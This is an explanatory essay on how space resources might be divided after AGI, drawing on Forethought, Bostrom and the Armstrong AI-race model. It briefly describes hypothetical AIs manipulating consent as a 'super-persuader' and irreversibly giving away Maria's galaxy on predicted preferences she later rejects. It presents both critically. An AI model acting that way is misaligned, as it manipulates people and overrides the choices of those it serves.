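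Forethought argues that these powers are necessary even if every colony can defend itself against its neighbours. A colony could create enormous suffering within its own borders, and outsiders could not intervene. It might also discover a way to destroy everything around it. One speculative example is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys all the matter it reaches. The laws of physics may not permit this. But if each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a disaster, about 20 of them would produce one, and punishing those responsible afterwards would be pointless.

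The guards could also make long-distance trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. Hedonium and copies of Earl might look much the same from a distance. If Andy cheats, Earl might learn of it only after keeping his side of the bargain for two million years. If both agreed to let their local guards check and enforce the contract, neither would have to trust the other.

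The most obvious danger is locking in bad rules. Rules that covered too much and were hard to change could halt moral progress, but if they were too easy to change, somebody might rewrite them for selfish reasons. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the guards, for example after everyone had voted for a new prohibition. But votes from most of the reachable universe could never get to Earth, so each region would need its own way to amend the rules. Otherwise, most of the universe's inhabitants would live under laws they had no part in making.

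All the guards might also share the same bug. Forethought suggests using different designs, but this increases the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw and every colony uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that all the guards fail together. With 100 independent designs, each used by the same number of colonies, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but each failure would affect only 1% of colonies. Using many designs is safer if a failure harms only the colonies where it happens, but much more dangerous if one rogue colony can destroy all the others.

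Surveillance could make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Forethought would restrict close surveillance to very serious harms and allow looser monitoring for minor offences such as avoiding taxes. The guards could also switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact with each other, since a disaster in one could no longer spread, but they would then no longer prevent torture. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without a strong guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules.

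Even a perfectly reliable guard might not protect the resident of Alexander's moon. If the rules protected only the galaxy's owner, the guard would help Amodei's heirs take the moon back. The resident would be safe only if the rules also gave residents rights against owners, such as a permanent claim to their home and the sunlight reaching it.

### The terms compared

The table gives the main terms of each proposal. The proposals in the last three rows would need something like the nightwatchman to enforce them outside the solar system.

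| Proposal | Who receives | What they receive | Can they sell it? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Potentially everyone, depending on how the money is spent | Part of a company's extreme profits | They can spend the money, but have no lasting claim to sell | Courts, under a contract the company signed |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can afford to invest | Shares in AI companies | Yes | The host country's courts and government |
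| Public wealth fund | Usually one country's citizens | Payments from shares the fund holds | Usually not | The government that runs the fund |
| Plan A's dividend | Citizens, with some benefits for other countries | Yearly income linked to computing power | They can spend the income | National governments |
| Plan A's tickets | Everyone, with a tenth of resources set aside for altruists | A chance of owning stars and galaxies | Yes, perhaps after a wait | A new treaty, and perhaps a guard on every probe |
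| The critic's unsellable shares | Everyone | A permanent share of space | No | The same, plus courts that refuse to recognise sales |
| The critic's later rounds | Whoever a future competition or civic process selects | Space further and further from Earth | Undecided | Institutions that don't exist yet |

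## Could the choice be left until later, or to superintelligent AI?

The critic of Plan A would leave most of space to institutions that don't exist yet. One argument for leaving the whole division to them is that nobody needs the resources of other galaxies this decade. Another is that, if humanity avoids catastrophe, later generations will know more about what space contains, what digital minds are like and what people want once they are rich. They may also have superintelligent AI to advise them, or to decide for them.

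### What would waiting cost?

Delaying the decision about how to divide distant galaxies would lose very few of them. About one in five billion becomes unreachable each year, so a thousand years of debate would lose 0.00002% of the total. A bad division could waste much more of their value. If deciding now carried a 30% risk of a division only half as good as the one people would choose later, the expected loss would be 15%, as much as from 750 million years of delay at the present rate.

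Waiting to use the Sun's energy would mean giving up more. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, so a ban on collecting the rest would limit the economy to what fits on Earth. People could still become very rich, but any country that broke the ban could soon dwarf the others.

Another reason to wait is that early rules may last. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently, and lock-in is the extreme case. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions built from AGI could competently pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

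Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how this might work. A government trains an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, and makes every military and police robot obey the constitution too. It stores copies of the AI in several places. To check that later versions haven't drifted, officials reload the original and question it, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant.

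People can also keep an arrangement going because they like it. A family that owned a galaxy could be free to give it away for a billion years and never do so. Forethought therefore puts more weight on path dependence than on whether change is impossible.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its dominance wouldn't be permanent. But that would matter little to anyone who got nothing in the division.

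### Rules that expire

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill advises delaying large-scale mining and settlement of space, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A law might lapse after 20 years unless people reauthorised it. The limit could instead be a certain amount of computation, since fast digital minds might get through centuries of argument in one calendar year. Restrictions on space could also start only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that thought this would never happen would expect to give up nothing by agreeing to them.

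The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

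"Viatopia" is Forethought's term for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Such a society can keep its options open before it knows how to divide galaxies, much as a teenager can get a good education before she knows what she wants to do with her life. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines how it might start. Once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country invites representatives from every other country to spend a month writing a constitution that covers space resources and the rights of AIs. If a month is too short, they adopt a temporary constitution for a year and keep talking. The process might take months with AI advice, or thousands of years if people did all the thinking themselves.

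One commenter replied that this example also describes a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. Another thought that people who favour rapid progress would see any short pause as the start of a very long one.

Temporary rules protect weaker countries only if privileges expire before restrictions do. Suppose a treaty bans claims to asteroids for 20 years. The country with the best spacecraft gains if the ban lapses, so it can refuse to renew it and start claiming asteroids. If instead the ban has no end date, but countries can apply for 20-year permits to mine particular asteroids, that country needs the others to renew its permits, and they can ask for something in return.

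Somebody also has to enforce the restrictions. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes MacAskill as wanting enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A body strong enough to keep everyone out of space might decide to claim it for itself.

### Who holds the resources in the meantime?

If nobody agrees on how to divide resources, people and governments will still use whatever they can reach. Forethought expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. Large-scale settlement may start only a few years after most people realise it is coming.

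Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) shows how taking resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Suppose the first country to build AGI comes to produce 90% of world output. Other countries would eventually copy its technology and catch up. But if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have them after the others caught up. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any existing international norm.

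Forethought leaves open whether the leader could also increase its share this way. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and competed for them. But head starts matter a lot when machines build more machines. Suppose two countries put solar collectors around the Sun and use the energy to build more, each doubling its collectors every year. If one starts five years earlier, it always has 32 times as many as the other. When the available space is full, it has 97% of the energy, and its rival has no room to catch up. A one-year head start would give it 67%, and a one-month head start 51%.

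Other countries might also react too late. Collectors that doubled every year would go from catching 1% of the Sun's light to all of it in under seven years.

A head start of several years may be unlikely, though. Any country able to build self-copying factories in space could probably build them on Earth too, and would know that even a year's delay might be ruinous. Rivals with the same technology would therefore start at nearly the same time. Secrecy would also be difficult, because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet and developing it would probably take an effort too large to hide, even if the first collectors might be passed off as equipment for an asteroid mine. But a country may not need space to pull ahead, because rapid growth on Earth might already have left its rivals far behind.

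How long a lead lasts depends partly on how quickly technology spreads. If American AIs teach German workers to build robots in German factories, the robots start out in Germany, where other companies can study them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected leaks and spying to fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

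Forethought considers whether a single company could do the same. If a company acquired $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because it expects machinery to double only about once a year just after AGI. At that rate the company would need nine years, which would give governments time to intervene. Growth could be faster if a burst of progress in software came first.

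Whoever controlled the Sun's energy would be well placed to claim other stars. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first to arrive could keep what they took. Owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on who got there first.

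Power can also become permanent in stages, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years use the time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Suppose they have a 10% risk of losing power in the first stage. If the risk stays at 10% in every stage, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If it halves with each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. A government that took charge of space only until people agreed on a division could extend its rule in the same way.

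### Agreeing before anyone has won

Negotiating early has an advantage, even though people know less. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody is yet sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people would rather have a moderate fortune for certain than gamble on an enormous one, so they could all gain from a kind of insurance in which the winner shares with the losers.

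Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, are competing for 100 units of resources. If they make no agreement, the winner takes everything. Each country's utility is the square root of what it gets, so 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give a utility of 5. If each has an even chance of winning, its expected utility is half of 10, or 5, the same as it would get from 25 units for certain. Both would therefore prefer any agreement that gave them more than 25 units each. An equal split would give each a utility of about 7.1.

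The table shows what happens as Northland becomes more likely to win. Southland will refuse an agreement that is worse for it than gambling, and Northland will refuse one that leaves it with too little.

| Northland's chance of winning | Least Southland would accept | Most Northland would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 80% | 4 | 36 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Once Northland has won, sharing only makes it worse off, so Southland has to rely on its generosity. But while Northland has only an 80% chance of winning, it would be better off with a guaranteed 80 units than with an 80% chance of all 100. Forethought makes the same argument about the United States and China, that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

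More countries also have leverage if bargaining happens early. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have important parts of the AI chip industry. New chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries could ask for a share of the gains while the leading country still needed them. Their position would weaken once the leader's robots could make everything at home. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

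The gains from an early agreement could still disappear for several reasons. One is that the countries may not be risk-averse. If twice the resources were always worth twice as much to them, with even odds each would insist on at least 50 units, and neither would gain from agreeing. People who want to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible may think this way. Even so, the countries would have a reason to agree if competing wasted resources. If a contest destroyed 20 of the 100 units, each would expect only 40, and both would prefer to split the 100 equally beforehand.

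Overconfidence can also prevent agreement. If Northland and Southland each thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64 units, but there are only 100 to divide. More information might then make agreement easier by showing them that they couldn't both be right.

Such a bargain would not necessarily be fair either, because real countries know a good deal about where they stand. If Southland had only a 1% chance of winning, Northland would give it less than 2 units, however many people lived there. People sometimes compare this kind of uncertainty with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", but in that thought experiment people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

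The winner must also keep its promise after it has won. Forethought suggests that two countries could train all their military and police AIs to uphold a treaty, with each able to inspect the other's systems. This would require a much better understanding of how AIs work than anyone has now. The treaty could have an end date, so its terms need not be locked in forever.

### Could a superintelligence decide instead?

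A superintelligent adviser might find better trades between people with different aims, or use realistic simulations to compare voting systems before anyone adopted one. Forethought thinks people are more likely to rely too little on such advice than too much. Governments may be slow to buy AI systems or learn to trust them, and events may move too quickly for them to catch up.

But the advice depends on whose aims the AI serves. If a company's board and a world assembly each asked their own AI how to divide the solar system, they might get conflicting answers even if both AIs were honest and made no mistakes. Forethought expects the board of whichever project builds superintelligence to have the final say by default, including when the AI's written instructions are unclear.

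Advice from an AI with good character might lead its users to choose something better than what they first wanted. Forethought compares this with a president who has principled advisers rather than yes-men. But companies may prefer an AI whose moral judgements are predictable, uncontroversial and close to the status quo. Such an AI would probably start from people's existing property claims, which are what is in dispute.

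Better knowledge also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods that represent people's wishes better than electing whoever gets the most votes, yet hardly any major institution has adopted one. Changing the method would change who has power, so the people in power have little reason to do it. Similarly, a superintelligence could prove that a division was unfair and still fail to persuade the people who benefited from it.

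Some people might ask an AI to work out what everyone would want after long reflection, and then carry it out. Suppose it predicts that Maria, after many years of thought, would want to give most of her galaxy to digital minds, so it does that now. Twenty years later, she has thought carefully and disagrees. The AI could reply that she still hasn't thought for long enough, but if it can always say that, nothing she concludes can count against its prediction. Parents make decisions for their children partly on the understanding that the children will later be able to make their own. If Maria can't get back what the AI gave away, she doesn't have that chance, so the AI didn't make the decision on her behalf.

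Maria's agreement might not settle the matter either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. An adviser would help Maria only if it did not answer to the company that wanted her galaxy.

Letting an AI make a decision is safer if people can reverse it. For example, if an AI assigned 20-year mining permits and people thought it had done badly, they could give the job to someone else. They could not correct its decisions this way if it assigned permanent ownership of galaxies.

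### What has to be settled early?

People can put off deciding how much each person finally gets, but only if early rules about who may claim resources stop anyone from taking everything first. A treaty could establish that arriving first does not give anyone ownership, and require temporary permits to mine asteroids or collect sunlight in space.

The treaty would also have to limit how much any one permit holder could control. If five groups each had a fifth of the Sun's energy and one refused to leave when its permit expired, the other four together would have four times as much energy as it did. If one group had 60%, the others might be unable to make it leave.

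Rules about amendments need even more care, because whoever can change them can change everything else. If permit holders could amend the treaty by themselves, they would probably make their permits permanent. If every adult had a vote, people might copy themselves to win. Bostrom and colleagues mention one remedy, splitting a person's vote with any new people they create, but children from large families would then have less say.

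Other questions can stay open for a long time. People don't yet have to choose between Plan A's tickets and the critic's unsellable shares, or decide which galaxies to keep as nature reserves and which to fill with people. They could also release space in stages.

But they do need a rule about launches before the first probe leaves for another star. Forethought would hold back all such probes until people had reflected enough to settle what rules each one must carry and enforce. A radio message sent a year after a probe left at 99% of the speed of light would take 99 years to catch up with it, and the owner could have built the probe to ignore the message.

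## Does discussing the division now make things worse?

Agreeing on rules for launching probes requires discussing who should get what, and Lermen thinks such discussion can do harm. He compared building or funding AI in the hope of getting a galaxy to joining Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members poisoned themselves in 1997 to reach a spaceship they thought was following a comet.

Discussing the division could make things worse even if every claim about galaxies were true. A newspaper can cause a run on a bank by correctly reporting that the bank is short of cash.

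### Why would anyone who knows the danger be tempted?

Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if she stays out of AI and 30.001% if she joins a leading company. She faces nearly all of that risk either way, and if humanity survives, her shares might buy a galaxy, so joining is probably in her own interest. But among 8 billion people, the extra risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and a thousand engineers who reason as she does would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

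It is less clear how much the promise of a galaxy adds to her other reasons for joining. Leading companies already pay some young researchers millions of dollars. If she mainly wants comfort, a galaxy adds little to that, so the promise should most attract people whose ambitions have no natural limit.

How much an investor helps fund an AI company depends on what they buy. Buying new shares pays for chips and salaries, while buying existing shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, though a higher share price helps it raise money later. On Lermen's view, Trammell and Patel's advice to invest in private AI firms is therefore more dangerous than advice to hold a broad fund.

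*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 critique of *AI 2040*, is more concerned about the expectation that the distribution of wealth will become permanent. It argues that if people expect their share to be fixed forever when AGI arrives, each of them has a reason to grab as much as possible first. They may make reckless bets, cut corners or oppose safety measures that would delay their gains.

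Not everyone would oppose delay, though. An employee whose shares will be worth billions if her company wins soon has a reason to hurry. A nurse who saves $10,000 a year will have ten times as much to invest if AGI arrives in 20 years instead of two, so fear of a freeze should make him want AI to slow down. Most people are more like the nurse, but the employee has far more influence over how carefully her company tests its models.

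### What has the "permanent underclass" slogan done?

The journalist Jasmine Sun writes in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, that most people she knows in the AI industry expect the typical person to do badly, and that they have no idea what to do about it. She interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts for the essay (*Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, 2026). Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Sun, says Sun found a range of motives among people building advanced AI, including hope for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and a desire to secure their own future in case a permanent underclass forms.

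This fits the critic's fears, but it does not show that the slogan changed what anyone did. People can have several reasons for taking a very well-paid job, and many would surely have taken it even if nobody had coined the phrase.

The slogan may also discourage people. Moneywise quotes a viral post by the investor Deedy Das about tech workers who feel helpless and wonder why they should work for "peanuts". People who have given up aren't cutting corners to win a race. It is also hard to tell how seriously people mean the slogan. Moneywise describes the idea as part joke and part real fear, and in *Will AI Create a Permanent Underclass*, Truex began his interview with Sun by asking whether the people who talk about it are sincere.

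All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who fear a permanent underclass are more likely to join AI companies, take financial risks or oppose safety rules than similar people who don't. Alexander thinks the main harm is wasted talent. The person he makes fun of in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* spends the most important years in history making business software. If most people respond that way, the slogan does less harm than Lermen fears, because business software is rarely dangerous.

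### What do politicians and voters hear?

The critic also worries about how the argument will sound in politics. The argument is that a permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in it is rich by today's standards, but the critic expects people to drop that condition as they repeat it and just say that a permanent underclass is fine. Politicians might well hear the argument because, according to the critic, people at the highest levels of government read *AI 2027*. Moving the galaxy auctions out of Plan A's main text makes this less likely, but the epilogue is still public.

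People do seem to drop the condition that catastrophe is avoided, but so far they have responded with alarm rather than acceptance. Sun describes a nightmare in which ordinary people lose their economic leverage, which is much worse than owning only a moon. In May 2026 Ro Khanna, a congressman whose district is in Silicon Valley, told graduates in Boston that AI must serve workers, not billionaires. Fortune (2026) reports that the audience erupted in approval, while crowds at other graduation ceremonies booed speakers who favoured AI.

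The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *AI's permanent underclass problem*, similarly argues that AI companies were in effect telling people that AI would put them on welfare forever and might also wipe out humanity. He finds it unsurprising that voters reacted badly, and says that nearly every recent poll shows Americans turning against AI. But people may dislike AI for many other reasons, and a general fall in support doesn't show which one matters most.

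According to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, Americans also used the word "underclass" in an earlier debate, for poor people whose position experts attributed to both government policy and a culture of dysfunction. Congress passed laws about them. Politicians who remember that debate might be quicker to blame people who lose their jobs to AI than to share wealth with them.

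Lermen might welcome some of the anger. If talk of shareholders owning galaxies makes voters demand strict limits on AI, those limits could slow the technology he fears. But the same talk might also draw engineers into the industry, and there is no good evidence about which effect is larger.

### Could a promise to share make a race safer?

A credible promise to share could have the opposite effect from the one Lermen fears, because rivals who expect to do well even if they lose have less reason to take risks to win. The simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps to test this. The model does not include sharing, but one of its quantities can represent it.

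Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The most capable team usually wins when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by neglecting safety.

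Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 0.5, enmity is 1 and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both begin with complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/0.5, or two percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which is 1 at this stage, so the team's expected payoff rises by 0.02. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra 1% chance of disaster, which reduces that payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits overall from lowering its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

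As both teams lower their safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Once *s* reaches 0.25, a team that cut its safety by another 0.01 would gain 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, and lose the same amount. Both teams therefore stop there, with a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, they would stop at *s* = 0.5. In general, *n* teams stop at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

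The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to show the chance of disaster in this example, depending on what the teams know.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, but not by much when each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so lowering its safety seldom leaves it worse off, and it takes large risks even if it hardly minds losing. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers' situation was close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for their models, so the last column may be more realistic.

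Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. To see what a promise to share might do, suppose the prize is 100 units and utility is the square root of what each side gets, as in the example of Northland and Southland. If the winner keeps 80 units and gives the loser 20, their utilities are about 8.9 and 4.5. Losing is then half as good as winning, so enmity is 0.5. Splitting the prize 64 to 36 would reduce enmity to 0.25.

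The promise has to be believable. If each side planned to honour the 80–20 split but saw only a 50% chance that its rival would honour it, losing would look much worse. Enmity would be 0.75, and the chance of disaster in the first column would be 67% instead of 50%.

### What the model leaves out

The model can't test Lermen's claim that a large prize attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away, because every team in it is already racing and none can drop out. But new teams would matter a great deal. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80%, higher than the 75% for two teams with an enmity of 1. A promise to share only with other competitors could therefore backfire, because it would give outsiders a reason to start an AI project, which a promise to share with everyone would not.

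The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI work well in the real world. Another idea in that discussion was to add a government regulator. Either could make a race less dangerous even if the rivals hated each other.

Countries could stay hostile out of fear even when the winner has promised to be generous. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, America's would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and America could easily crush China. China might race to prevent that even if the United States had promised to make every Chinese citizen rich. Forethought suggests protecting countries' sovereignty after AGI so that they feel less need to build it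 themselves. It also warns that measures to keep one country from dominating, such as helping other democracies gain a larger role in making chips, could encourage an arms race if governments handle them badly.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players act out possible futures of AI. Facilitators reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. But these are impressions, and the facilitators did not compare games in which players had promised to share with games in which they hadn't.

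A shared fear of disaster may not be enough to make countries believe each other's promises. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and how to distribute the gains. Friedman means this as a criticism of Plan A, but it is also a reason to discuss the division early, because a country can't count on a share until somebody has said how large it will be.

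### What if people expect to bargain for their share?

According to the critic, Plan A's supplement on space governance identifies a related danger. If people expect bargaining power to determine the division, they will spend the crucial years of AI progress competing for that power instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

For example, suppose two groups will split 100 units in proportion to how much each has spent on gaining influence. If both have spent 10, one group can spend another unit and raise its share from 50% to 52.4%, gaining 2.4 units. The other group then does the same. They stop when each has spent 25, because spending another unit would gain them less than one unit. Each still gets 50 units, but together they have spent 50 that could have gone to making AI safe. If they had agreed on an equal split beforehand, and both expected it to last, neither would have had a reason to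 spend anything.

The critic thinks the epilogue to *AI 2040* creates the problem its own supplement warns about, because people who expect to buy galaxies with their wealth on Earth will try to get as much of it as they can. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, finds a similar problem in the plan's safety rules. Under those rules, countries vote on whether to allow a risky training method, and the votes are weighted by bargaining clout. The critique objects that a real agreement should limit the use of force, not just make it better informed. Such a rule would also give countries a reason to build up their clout before the vote.

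### Which kinds of discussion do harm?

Lermen's charge is most convincing against advice to get rich before AGI, especially by joining or funding the leading AI companies. Such advice gives people a personal reason to speed up something that may be dangerous for everyone. It also can't work for everyone who follows it, because one person's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks.

Forecasts of inequality could lead people to seek a larger share for themselves or to support redistribution. Trammell and Patel predict that ownership will become extremely concentrated unless governments tax capital heavily. A reader who believes them could buy AI shares or vote for the tax. If people repeat the forecast without mentioning the tax, buying shares will seem like the only sensible response. Keeping quiet would not help much, since people who already expect to own galaxies would go on preparing,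 while everyone else would know less about what they might lose.

The racing model supports discussing proposals to share if rivals would trust them and people could benefit without entering the race. The critic's warning about politics applies only to those that treat permanent inequality as acceptable. If every living person got an equal share that nobody could sell, people would have much less reason to grab wealth before AGI, and a politician could shorten the proposal to "everyone gets the same" without losing much of its meaning.
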